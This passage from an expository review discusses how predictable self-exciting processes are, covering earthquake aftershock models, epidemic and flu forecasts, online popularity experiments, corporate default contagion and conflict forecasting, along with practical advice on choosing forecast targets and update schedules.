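Two of the five neural models could simulate fast enough for daily forecasts. For each day, Stockman and colleagues tested whether the observed number of earthquakes was plausible given 10,000 simulations of that day. A correct model should pass this test about 95% of the time. Across five datasets, ETAS passed on 88% to 96% of days, one neural model on 69% to 86%, and the other on 0.5% to 88%. But most days are quiet, so a model can pass often without forecasting aftershock sequences well. All three models performed poorly on the busiest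 days and at first underestimated the number of aftershocks of the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake.

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, combined the two approaches by giving a neural network the cumulative rate from a fitted ETAS model as an extra input. The network's other input covers only the 20 most recent earthquakes, and the ETAS rate adds information about earlier ones. On the 2016–2017 sequence in central Italy, the combination forecast the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more better than ETAS or a purely neural model, but only when the input history also included smaller earthquakes. It also had the best timing score on five Californian catalogues when these included the smallest usable magnitudes.

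Xiong and colleagues found no consistent improvement in forecasts of magnitude, which supports the ETAS assumption that magnitudes don't depend on the past. Their tests are retrospective and score forecasts updated after each earthquake, so the improvement in forecasts of timing may not hold for forecasts issued a day or a week ahead.

### One week ahead

At a horizon of a week, the spread of the forecast matters as much as its mean. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) studied weekly counts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more in the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains, on a grid of cells three degrees wide. Over 144 weeks, a cell had three or more earthquakes in a week six times. A Poisson distribution with ETAS rates gave an expected count of only 0.72 such cases.

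Adding one parameter for extra spread raised the expected number to 4.45, consistent with six. Simulating the aftershocks within each week also gave a realistic number of busy weeks, but overestimated the total number of earthquakes by about a quarter. Alim repeated the test on new data from 2024 to September 2026, with all models fitted to earlier years. The Poisson forecasts failed again, while all but one of the forecasts with extra spread passed.

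A neural network had seemed to beat a linear model on the same data. Once Alim gave the linear model a separate average rate for each cell, the network's advantage shrank to 3.4%, all of it from one of 4,420 cell-weeks. Apparently, the network had mostly learned which cells are usually active.

Weekly forecasts for Italy have similar problems. *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models* (2024) reports that various models were substantially miscalibrated, meaning that the number of earthquakes they forecast did not, on average, match the number that occurred.

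### Years ahead

Building codes and insurance premiums are based on the chance of strong shaking over decades. At that horizon, the average rate matters far more than recent earthquakes. In Helmstetter and Sornette's simulated region, the long-run rate of five earthquakes a day implies about nine of magnitude 7 or more in 50 years. A magnitude 7 earthquake today would eventually lead to nearly 1,300 aftershocks, of which about 0.13 on average would be magnitude 7 or more. A 10% error in the average rate would change the 50-year forecast by 0.9 earthquakes, seven times as much.

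The aftershock rate also soon becomes small compared with the region's normal earthquake rate. One year after the magnitude 7 earthquake, its aftershocks would add about 3% to the region's expected rate, and after ten years about 0.3%. Close to the fault, the increase would stay large for longer. If all the aftershocks occurred in an area that normally has 1% of the region's earthquakes, the expected rate there would still be about four times normal after a year and roughly a quarter above normal after ten.

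Even the average rate of earthquakes on a single fault is hard to estimate from past earthquakes. Large ones may be centuries apart, so a modern catalogue often contains one or none. Geologists can instead measure the fault's length and how fast its two sides move past each other. Together, these limit how large the fault's earthquakes can be and how often they can occur.

A large earthquake releases strain that may take centuries to build up again, so the same stretch of fault may be less likely to produce another one for a long time. Stockman and colleagues note that ETAS can't represent this release of stress, because earthquakes in the model can only raise the chance of later ones. UCERF3-ETAS includes it through its long-term fault model.

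*Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy*, by Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues, assesses ten-year forecasts from an experiment that began in 2010. The best models used catalogues of more than 100 years together with information on faults. The ranking of the models stayed stable over time, so ten years may be enough to tell good long-term models from poor ones in Italy. But none of the models adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space. The experiment compared long-term models with one another, so it doesn't measure how much data on recent earthquakes would have improved a ten-year forecast.

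## Epidemics and online sharing

Infections and reshared posts pass from person to person, so they resemble the branching structure of a Hawkes process more closely than earthquakes do. Unlike in a steady process, however, the branching ratio n, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number, varies as people become immune or change their behaviour. A single outbreak or post also dies out eventually, whereas a region keeps having earthquakes.

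### How chance builds up in an epidemic

Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty*, calculated how much chance alone can change an epidemic when the forecaster knows every parameter. Suppose one person starts an outbreak at time s. Let M(t, s) and V(t, s) be the mean and variance of the number of people infected by time t. If people infect others one at a time and nobody stops being infectious early, their equation becomes

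V(t, s) = ∫ φ(u)·[M(t, s+u)² + V(t, s+u)] du, with u running from 0 to t − s

Here φ is the kernel, which may also change with the date. The M² term comes from chance in how many people the first person infects and when. The V term adds the variance of the outbreaks that those people start. If the kernel doesn't change with the date, V depends only on an outbreak's age, so the variance at any age depends partly on the variance at earlier ages. The full equation also accounts for differences in how long people stay infectious.

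The build-up is easier to follow by generation. If each case infects a Poisson number of people, the variance of the number of cases in generation k, divided by the square of its mean, is

1/M₁ + 1/M₂ + … + 1/M_k

where M₁, M₂ and so on are the expected numbers of cases in each generation. Every generation adds to the relative variance, and the smallest generations add the most.

Suppose an outbreak starts with one case, and the expected number rises to 2, 4 and 8, falls to 4 and 2, then rises again to 4 and 7. The variance is 56 at the first peak and 99 at the second, even though the second peak has a lower mean. The relative variance from the first wave carries over to the second, and the trough adds more because only a few cases then determine how large the next wave will be.

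Penn and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated epidemic whose branching ratio swings between about 0.3 and 1.9. The second wave had a lower mean than the first but a higher variance. At the start, most of the variance came from the randomness of individual cases, but later most of it was passed down from earlier generations.

They also proved that the variance of the number of new infections exceeds the mean as soon as third-generation cases are possible, even without superspreading (a few people infecting many others). Superspreading can still greatly increase the forecast error. For an outbreak that starts with one case and grows with n = 3, the relative error due to chance settles at 71% if everyone is equally infectious, but at 187% if the expected number of people each person infects varies with a standard deviation 1.4 times the mean.

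The sum also shows why chance matters less during sustained growth. At n = 2, each generation is twice as large as the last and adds half as much relative variance, so starting from 100 cases, the relative error after ten generations is 10%. The error is 32% at n = 1 and 64% at n = 0.8. Penn and colleagues consider long periods of growth rare, because immunity, caution and public health measures tend to keep n near 1.

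### SARS in Hong Kong and COVID-19 in Britain

Penn and colleagues applied the method to the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong, using 114 daily counts of people who developed symptoms. They estimated how n changed over time and how differently the epidemic could have turned out. If n had been at the upper end of its 95% range throughout, the outbreak might have died out early or grown to more than six times its actual size. If n had been at the lower end, even a bad outcome would have been about as large as the real epidemic.

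The sixfold figure combines chance with a pessimistic estimate of n, so it doesn't measure the effect of chance alone. It also assumes that n is at its upper limit every day, which is less likely than n reaching that limit on any single day.

In their forecast from day 60, they held n constant at values between 0.38 and 0.83, its 95% range on that day. The range of outcomes was about 1.3 times as wide with chance included as with parameter uncertainty alone. Both ranges contained the actual outcome, so this one forecast isn't enough to tell which had the right coverage.

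One forecast for Britain simulated a COVID-19 epidemic starting on 31 January 2020 to predict the number of deaths by 16 March. It used only estimates available at the time, including a reproduction number between 2 and 4, and no data on deaths. The predicted range that ignored chance contained the actual number of deaths. With chance included, the upper limit was more than four times that number.

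They then extended the forecast, assuming that all transmission stopped on 17 March and that later deaths would occur only among people already infected. The forecast's upper limit was still 2.5 times the actual number of deaths, even though transmission had continued.

The British epidemic was growing fast, which should limit the role of chance, but the simulation began with very few cases. A forecaster starting from a reliable count of several thousand infections would have faced much less random variation.

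Penn and colleagues conclude that ignoring chance becomes a more serious error as the horizon lengthens. This can't be true during steady growth, because an error in the growth rate eventually adds more to the forecast error than chance does. Their conclusion fits epidemics better when n is near 1, because each new generation then adds about as much relative variance as the last.

### Why the turning point is hard to forecast

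New infections start to fall when n drops below 1, so forecasting the peak means forecasting when that will happen. *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with a model of COVID-19 in Spain. In the model, people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another, for example to do essential jobs. The epidemic comes under control only if few enough people remain outside confinement.

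With the median values from Castro and colleagues' fit, 6.2% of people outside confinement enter it each day and 0.7% of confined people leave, so about 10% of people remain outside in the long run. This is above the 4.9% threshold for control, so infections grow more slowly but don't peak until many people have become immune. If only 0.3% left each day, 4.6% would remain outside and active cases would peak 87 days after confinement began. At 0.2% a day, the peak would come after 62 days.

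These futures are hard to tell apart in early data. After 18 days of confinement, leaving rates of 0.7% and 0.3% a day produce numbers of active cases that differ by only 6%. Castro and colleagues had 18 days of such data when they made their first forecast, on 29 March 2020. They estimated a 26% chance that confinement would bring the epidemic to a peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow the growth.

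Active cases actually peaked around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which changed the rates the forecast depended on, so the date of the peak doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The end of the epidemic remained uncertain even after the peak. The forecast made with data up to 9 May gave a range of about three months, centred on the end of October, for when active cases would fall below 1,000.

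Castro and colleagues argue that better data wouldn't solve the problem. They generated error-free data from their own model, using parameters that make confinement fail, and fitted the model to the growth phase. The fit still gave a 3% chance that confinement would succeed and a wide range of later case numbers. But their method assumed that the data contained errors of unknown size. A forecaster who knew that both the data and the model were exact could have worked out the parameters from a short record. The test shows how much small errors harm forecasts near the threshold, but it doesn't establish a limit that no data could overcome.

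The model in the Spanish study does not include randomness in infections, so chance would add to the uncertainty. Other outbreaks have been just as hard to forecast. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reports that three turning points of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto could be detected only 5 to 10 days after they happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that forecasts of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

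Knowing what will push n below 1 can help. In Brazil, mosquito numbers fall sharply from May each year, which gave forecasters a likely latest date for the turning point. *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* (Drake, 2005) describes a similar case, in which the timing of meningitis epidemics closely followed seasonal winds but their size did not. Drake suggests that precise forecasts of size may be impossible for directly transmitted diseases, however good the information.

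### Flu and COVID-19 forecasts by weeks ahead

Forecast hubs collect predictions from many research groups before the outcomes are known and score them all the same way. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run one for influenza, called FluSight, in almost every season since 2013–14. The CDC also combines the submitted forecasts into an "ensemble" forecast.

*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) covers forecasts of weekly hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. In 2021–22, only 6 of 23 models beat a baseline that carries the latest weekly count forward, and in 2022–23, 12 of 18 did. Accuracy and the coverage of 95% intervals both worsened as the horizon grew.

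Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, found that forecast errors were three to five times as large 20 weeks ahead as one week ahead. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* scored predictions by 12 expert volunteers for chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then new to the Americas. Fewer than a third of their predictions were within 10% of the actual cumulative count one week ahead, and more than half were off by over 50% ten weeks ahead.

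The timing of a flu season is harder to forecast than the size of its peak. In *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, forecast skill was highest for peak size and for flu activity in the coming weeks, and generally low for the week when the season would start or peak. This agrees with the Spanish results, since both dates depend on when n crosses 1.

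The 2025–26 flu season shows how quickly the forecast range widens while cases are rising. On 10 December 2025, the ensemble in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) gave a likely range of 5,400 to 26,800 admissions for the week ending 27 December. A weekly growth factor 1.7 times as high produces this fivefold difference over three weeks. Flu activity peaked in late December, according to NAIIS (2026), a US immunization partnership, so the forecast covered the period just before the turning point.

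CDC reported in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* that forecasts had again become less accurate during rapid changes that season. Its *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (November 2026) repeated that the ensemble may not reliably predict such changes, although 36 groups were contributing to it by then.

Combining models still helps. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that the ensemble ranked among the best forecasts every year, while no type of model was consistently better than the others. However, Delphi's *season summary 2025*, from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that most models' 95% flu intervals contained fewer than 95% of the outcomes.

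Forecasts for a whole year can be much less accurate when n is close to 1. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected 721 measles cases in the United States in 2026, with a 50% interval of 306 to 1,572 (*Respiratory Outlook 2025/26 Monthly Update*, 2025). By late February, 1,136 cases had already been confirmed, and forecasters raised their estimate to more than 5,000 in that month's update. A 50% interval should miss half the time, so one miss is weak evidence against the forecast, but a sevenfold revision in four months shows how uncertain the year's total still was in October.

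Totals across diseases can be more predictable than counts for each disease, because some errors offset one another. CDC's August 2025 outlook covered the coming season of flu, COVID-19 and RSV. The agency's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* found that the combined peak was within the expected range, although the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected.

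### The same songs in separate worlds

An epidemic happens only once, so researchers can't directly observe how differently it might have turned out. Online, they can run the same process several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

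The site randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the songs and bands, while those in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with zero downloads and had the same songs and a similar audience, so if a song did much better in one world than in another, the difference came from chance, amplified by feedback. The song's downloads in the independent group showed how appealing it was without feedback.

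Salganik and colleagues ran two experiments, each with about 700 visitors per world. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a single list with the most downloaded at the top, which made the feedback stronger.

Download counts made successful songs more successful and unsuccessful ones less so. They also made success less predictable. A song's share of all downloads differed more between two worlds than between two randomly chosen parts of the independent group. Hidden differences in quality can't explain the differences between worlds, since the songs were identical in every world. Both effects of the counts were larger in the second experiment.

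Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts (2007) gives the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 in the independent group but first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five.

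This is the clearest evidence that feedback can make an individual item's success hard to predict in advance. Even a forecaster who knew each song's appeal exactly could not have named the winner in a given world. But the experiment doesn't test forecasts made after the first downloads, and feedback that preserves early chance leads should make early download counts more informative. Ranks can also exaggerate the differences, because a few downloads may move a mid-ranking song many places.

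In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether false early popularity would last. They reversed the displayed download counts so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. The very best songs, however, recovered from their poor start despite the feedback, so their quality predicted their success better at longer horizons.

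### Videos with the same early views

Real platforms have far more items than Music Lab, but they lack its separate worlds. Miotto, Kantz and Altmann (2017), in *Stochastic dynamics and the predictability of big hits in online videos*, tracked the daily views of more than a million YouTube videos published between December 2011 and March 2013. Videos that had the same number of views after three days, either exactly 50 or exactly 100, had widely different view counts by day 20, and many videos with a weak start became popular.

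On average, a video's gain in views the next day was proportional to the views it already had. Individual gains varied so much around this average that the videos' ranking changed and the hits were hard to predict. The ranking would have stayed fixed if every video had grown at exactly the average rate. The distribution of gains had such a heavy tail that the measured standard deviation kept rising as more videos were included.

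Miotto and colleagues described the gains with a Lévy-stable distribution, which has infinite variance and allows occasional enormous jumps. From about the sixth day, its tail exponent was about 1.75, so a jump ten times as large was about 56 times as rare. Under a normal distribution, such a jump would be practically impossible.

They then took videos with 100 views after one day, which put them in roughly the top 15%, and calculated the chance that they would later reach the top 5%. Models with milder fluctuations gave chances that were far too low. The Lévy model matched the data over the first few days, but over longer periods even more videos reached the top 5% than it predicted.

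The divergence doesn't show how much of the unpredictability comes from feedback. The model treats all videos with the same number of views as identical, so it counts differences in quality, news coverage and promotion by YouTube as random noise. It also draws each day's noise independently. If some videos were better, they would do well for many days in a row, and more videos would reach the top than the model predicts. Miotto and colleagues attribute the gap to links between gains on different days, but slow feedback could cause such links too.

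### A Hawkes forecast at Facebook

A forecaster can reduce the hidden differences by using more information about each item. Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2022), in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons*, did this for Facebook posts, partly to help moderators check the posts that would spread furthest. Their method starts from a Hawkes process with an exponential kernel and no new background events. The earlier formula for the expected count over a time h then reduces to

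(λ/α)·(1 − e^(−αh)), with α = β(1−n)

where λ is the current rate of views and 1/α is the relaxation time. Fitting n and β separately for every post would take too long. Instead, the method uses machine learning to predict two numbers, α and the views expected over one reference horizon, and the formula converts them into a forecast for any other horizon.

Suppose α is 1 per day and the forecast for the next day is 10,000 more views. The formula then gives 3,500 more views in the next six hours, 15,500 in the next four days and 15,800 with no time limit. An α of about 1 per day is typical of the posts in the study, half of which received 95% of their views within about three days.

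The predictions use 1,889 features of the post, the page that published it and people's reactions. The post's existing views were by far the most useful for predicting how many more it would get. For predicting α, the page's characteristics and the record of its other posts were more useful. Information about the page helps to distinguish a post from a page that always draws a large audience from a post that has had a lucky start.

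Haimovich and colleagues tested the method's forecasts of final totals on 100,000 posts from October 2020. They compared the method with SEISMIC-CF, an earlier Hawkes method with a power-law kernel, adapted for Facebook.

| Posts | Median error, new method | Median error, SEISMIC-CF |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57% | 70% |
| Fewer than 1,000 views | 65% | 80% |
| More than 1,000 views | 55% | 69% |
| Less than a day old at the forecast | 45% | 67% |
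| More than a day old at the forecast | 57% | 74% |

The errors seem large for posts more than a day old, and they probably refer to the views still to come rather than the total. With α at 1 per day, a typical post has received 63% of its views after one day, so even a forecast of no further views would miss the total by only 37%.

For shorter horizons, they used 200,000 posts from November 2019 and forecast from one hour to seven days ahead. Beyond 24 hours, the best version was as accurate as separate models trained for each horizon. It also had a median error 7% lower, on average, than a single model that took the horizon as an input. Versions with a reference horizon of one or three hours did poorly at long horizons, while those with a reference horizon of three or six hours did best in the first few hours.

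These comparisons show that the exponential formula works well across horizons, but not how much the Hawkes model improves on a simple baseline. Haimovich and colleagues didn't report a forecast that multiplies a post's current views by the average growth of posts of the same age. They did try the reinforced Poisson process that had worked well for citations, but its median error on a small subset of posts was 410%.

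### Why the final size soon becomes predictable

When a post's activity fades within days, most of the views in its final total have soon already happened. The table assumes α = 1 per day and an expected total of 10,000 views. The third column shows the error in the total if the forecast of the remaining views is off by 50%. The last column shows the error due to chance alone when n = 0.8.

| Age of post | Share of views received | Error in the total if the remainder is off by 50% | Error due to chance |
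|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0% | 50% | 5.0% |
| 1 day | 63% | 18% | 3.0% |
| 2 days | 86% | 7% | 1.8% |
| 3 days | 95% | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The last column uses the long-run variance-to-mean ratio of 1/(1−n)², or 25. (The formula for this spread in the appendix by Haimovich and colleagues is wrong, and can give a smaller spread as feedback grows stronger.) For a large post, chance causes little error from the start, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many people the post will reach. The first day's views remove much of that uncertainty.

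Small posts are less predictable. For a post expected to get 100 views in total, the error due to chance is 50% at the start and still 11% after three days.

Under the same formula, a post's expected total is at least twice its current views if the current rate of new views multiplied by the relaxation time is at least the number of views so far. With a relaxation time of one day, a post with 10,000 views would need to be gaining at least 10,000 a day.

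The test can fail if something outside the process revives the post. Haimovich and colleagues examined one Facebook post that had several bursts of views, some days after publication, as new people reshared it. If a celebrity shares an old post, its remaining views can suddenly exceed those already received. As with citations, a late forecast of the total can look accurate without any skill. After three days, assuming no further views would miss the total by only 5%.

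## Choosing what to forecast when feedback is strong

When feedback is strong, even a perfect model can leave a forecast interval too wide to be useful. A forecaster can then often get a more useful answer by changing the question, for example from one item to a total over many items. These steps apply to any process in which events may trigger more events:

1. Check whether events really trigger events, whether the feedback is stable, and whether anything limits it.
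2. Choose a target, such as a pooled total, a ranking, or the chance of crossing a threshold.
3. Decide how often to update the forecast, using the relaxation time.
4. Repeat the forecast for several plausible values of the branching ratio n.

### Checking the feedback first

Companies often go bankrupt in clusters. One default can cause others through business ties and shared loans, but a recession also raises every firm's risk at once. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, tested both explanations on yearly default counts for Moody's-rated firms from 1920 to 2023. A model with only a year-to-year change in the economic environment fitted better than one with only contagion. Adding contagion to the environment model improved the fit substantially for all firms together and for the riskier, speculative-grade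 firms, but the evidence was weaker for investment-grade firms.

Modeling contagion helped when each further default raised the risk to the surviving firms, but added little when contagion was either on or off. The improvement persisted when Mori allowed a more flexible environment. However, the models treat successive years as independent, although a recession can span two, so a more realistic environment might explain some of what looks like contagion.

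The feedback may also change in strength over time. *Modelling corporate defaults* (2018) describes earlier studies that disagree about contagion, including one that found it had weakened in recent years and one that found none. A forecaster can fit the model separately to the earlier and later parts of a record. If the two estimates of n differ by more than their errors, the later part is the better guide, although its estimate is less precise because it uses less data.

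The last thing to check is how many people, firms or readers the process can still reach, because exponential growth slows once the process has reached a large share of them.

### Pooling items until shared shocks dominate

If the forecast errors of J similar items are independent, the relative error of their total is √J times smaller than that of a single item. In Golosovsky's simulation, the spread for a paper with 10 expected citations corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6. The average of 100 such papers would have a standard deviation of 0.6, so the relative error falls from 60% to 6%. For this reason, Golosovsky suggests using the model to forecast a journal's average citations.

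A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in a given year. Antonoyiannakis (2018), in *Impact Factors and the Central Limit Theorem*, puts the standard deviation of citations among papers at 10 or more. With a standard deviation of 10, chance typically moves the average by 1.4 for a journal with 50 papers and by less than 0.05 for one with 50,000. Accordingly, in 166,498 yearly impact factors, small journals filled both the top and bottom ranks, while very large ones stayed near the overall average.

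The calculation treats a journal's papers as a random draw from all papers, but editors select them. A forecaster who knows a journal's past averages will therefore make smaller errors than these figures. One exceptionally well-cited paper can still dominate a small journal's average, and the average doesn't help identify that paper in advance.

Pooling helps much less if the same shock hits many items. If the errors of any two items have a correlation ρ, the relative error of the total is

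(relative error of one item) × √(1/J + ρ(1 − 1/J))

Once the number of items J exceeds about 1/ρ, the shared part dominates and adding more items helps little. In Mori's data, 1.57% of firms defaulted in an average year and the correlation ρ between two firms was 0.011, so adding firms beyond about 90 helps little.

| Firms pooled | Relative error of total defaults if firms were independent | Relative error with a correlation of 0.011 |
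|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 115% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 85% |

A correlation that seems negligible for two firms accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the total for many firms. These figures assume that the forecaster knows only the long-run default rate. Interest rates, stock prices and recent defaults can predict some of the shared variation, and only the part they can't predict limits the forecast.

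### Ranges, thresholds and rankings

An expected value can hide the outcome that matters most. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, illustrate this with deaths in armed conflict. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both have an expected value of 1.2, but they call for very different preparations. (The published example has one death instead of two, which would give an expected value of 0.6.)

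Suppose a service in the running example (μ = 2, n = 0.8, β = 1 per month) can handle 200 events in the coming year. The chance of exceeding that number is about 0.3% if the current rate is 2 events a month, 4% if it is the normal 10, and 54% if it is 30. The expected totals for these three rates differ far less, at 84, 120 and 211. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 120 would give a chance below one in a billion, instead of 4%.

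The service could also set its capacity at a quantile, a value that the total has a stated chance of staying below. If each event beyond capacity costs nine times as much as each unit of unused capacity, the 90th percentile minimizes the expected cost. When the process starts from the normal rate, that percentile is about 173 events, well above the mean.

A ranking can be useful even when each outcome is uncertain. In *Multiperiod Corporate Default Prediction*, Duan, Sun and Wang (2011) ranked more than 12,000 US-listed companies by their risk of default. They scored the rankings with the accuracy ratio, which is 0% for a random ranking and 100% for a perfect one. The ratio was 93% at one month, 91% at three months, above 80% at six and twelve months, 73% at two years and 66% at three years. These scores come from the data used to fit the model, but tests on later years gave similar results.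 The model ranks firms by their own finances and two economy-wide variables, so its accuracy at three years doesn't show that the effect of past defaults lasts that long.

The probabilities for single firms stayed low. Three years before Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the model's estimate of its chance of default within three years was 1.7%. Three months before the failure, its one-year probability was still 6.6%, although Duan and colleagues note that this was about 30 times as high as three years earlier. A bank could have used that rise to limit its lending to Lehman, but not to conclude that Lehman would fail.

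The same model is less suitable for forecasting the total number of defaults. Duan and Fulop (2013), in *Multiperiod Corporate Default Prediction with the Partially-Conditioned Forward Intensity*, note that it omits correlations between firms beyond a single period. They added common factors, such as interest rates, to represent shared shocks.

### How often to update

A forecast becomes less accurate as events occur that it doesn't include. How quickly this happens depends on the relaxation time, which is 5 months in the running example. With monthly updates, the latest forecast explains on average 82% of the variance in the current rate. With updates every 5 months it explains 43%, and with yearly updates it explains 21%.

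With any exponential kernel, updating at intervals of one-fifth of the relaxation time gives the same 82%. At n = 0.95, the relaxation time is 20 months, so one update every four months is enough. Stronger feedback therefore allows less frequent updates if the kernel's delays stay the same.

With a power-law kernel, the update schedule should depend on the time since the last large event. For the earthquake kernel used earlier, each doubling of that time roughly halves the expected excess. A forecaster might therefore update one, two, four and eight days after a large earthquake, and restart the schedule if another one strikes.

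Adding new events to the history does not require re-estimating n. A few weeks of new data add little information about n, and refitting to a short recent window can change the forecast by chance alone.

### Scenarios for an uncertain branching ratio

If the forecaster isn't sure of n, a single forecast using the best estimate understates the uncertainty. The forecasts in the table start from a burst of 30 events a month and use a lower background rate for higher n, so that the long-run average stays at 10.

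| Branching ratio n | Background rate per month | Expected total for the coming year | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 300 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 185 | 39 | under 1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 211 | 56 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 260 | 86 | 29% |

The expected total rises by 41% from the first scenario to the last, but the chance of an extreme year rises far more. If the forecaster assigns 50% probability to the middle scenario and 25% to each of the others, the combined chance of more than 300 events is 11%, compared with 7% under the middle scenario alone.

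When researchers disagree about n as much as they do for financial markets, it is better to publish the separate scenarios as well, so that a reader who thinks n is 0.9 can use the row for that value.

### What weakening the feedback does

Sometimes people can change the feedback. A platform can make resharing harder, and a vaccine lowers the number of people each case infects. The next table compares two ways of reducing the average rate in the running example by a third. One lowers n from 0.8 to 0.7, and the other keeps n at 0.8 but removes a third of the background events. For the one-year figures, each process starts at its own normal rate.

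| | Original | Fewer background events (μ = 1.33) | Weaker feedback (n = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rate per month | 10 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Long-run variance of the count, per month | 250 | 167 | 74 |
| Relaxation time | 5 months | 5 months | 3.3 months |
| Standard deviation of the coming year's total | 40 | 32 | 25 |
| Chance of more than 200 events in the coming year | 4% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

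Both changes prevent the same number of events on average, but weakening the feedback (lowering n) reduces the long-run variance by 70%, while removing background events reduces it by 33%. Removing background events makes clusters rarer but not smaller. It also raises the relative error of the one-year forecast from 33% to 41%, whereas lowering n reduces it to 31%. Songs' success in the Music Lab experiment was also more predictable in the version with weaker feedback.

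At n = 0.7, the history explains 26% of the variance in next month's count, down from 40%, but the total uncertainty is smaller.

The benefit of weaker feedback takes time to appear if only new events trigger fewer others. After 3.3 months, the expected rate would still be about 7.9 events a month. In economic systems, weaker feedback may also reduce efficiency, since Bouchaud argues that pursuing efficiency there may be incompatible with resilience to rare extreme events.

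### Armed conflict from one month to three years ahead

Violence can provoke more violence, and some places also have lasting conditions that make conflict likely. Forecasts of armed conflict can benefit from both, but how useful they are at long range depends heavily on what they predict.

Von der Maase (2025), in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, trained a neural network called HydraNet on past conflict deaths in map cells about 55 km wide. It forecasts 36 months ahead by feeding its predictions back in as input. The main score is average precision, which is higher when the forecast ranks the cells that will have deaths above the others. For conflicts involving a government, the score fell from about 0.6 at the start of the 36 months to below 0.25 at the end. A random ranking would score about 0.005.

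Even after three years, the forecast was therefore far better than random. This doesn't show that recent events still helped, because a forecast can beat a random ranking just by ranking persistently violent places highest. Over the whole period, HydraNet scored 0.30, compared with 0.27 for an earlier version of VIEWS, a conflict early-warning system, and 0.13 for a forecast of no change. The paper doesn't compare the forecast for the last months with each cell's long-run average, which would be a better test.

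Other studies suggest a shorter limit for predicting changes in violence. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) tested forecasts based on news reports. Its best models scored almost twice as high as the baseline one month ahead, but their performance fell at three months and nearly collapsed at six. Training problems may explain part of this decline, since over 40% of one group of models had already failed during training at three months. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses a six-month horizon on the grounds that twelve months is probably too long for reliable dynamic prediction.

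A regional total can be forecast further ahead. VIEWS (2022) explains that its three-year forecasts for the Sahel keep the overall risk nearly constant but spread it more evenly across places, because the location of future violence becomes less certain. An aid agency could use such a forecast to set its regional budget, but not to predict which district will need supplies in three years.

A model's forecasts can also return to the long-run average too quickly. *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) found this pattern in forecasts for Ethiopia and the Central African Republic, where conflict was ongoing. A standard method gave a high chance of peace a year later, while an alternative that allows for errors in the model gave a high chance of conflict.

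Simple forecasts are hard to beat in this field. Hegre and colleagues report that a forecast of no change outperformed most models on common scores in an earlier VIEWS competition. Thirteen teams entered the next competition, which scored forecasts of the whole distribution of deaths. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that the organizers' own simple benchmark led both rankings in February 2025, with several months of the test left.

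### Saturation, damping and lasting leaders

The outcome can be predictable even when feedback is strong. Suppose a disease spreads in a closed population of 10,000 people who mix evenly and don't change their behaviour. Each case infects two others at first, but fewer as people become immune. If the outbreak doesn't die out early, it infects about 8,000 people in total, and chance changes that number by about 1%.

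Saturation also reduces the effect of errors in n. If the initial n is 2.1 instead of 2, the final total rises by about 3%. With unlimited growth, the same error would make the tenth generation 63% larger. The timing of the peak is harder to forecast than the final size, because chance events early on can delay or speed up the outbreak.

Damping makes the level of a process predictable only if it pulls the process back towards a known level. It has a different effect when people react to the number of cases. Bouchaud notes that people relax their precautions when a disease recedes, which can hold n close to 1, where the effects of random events keep accumulating.

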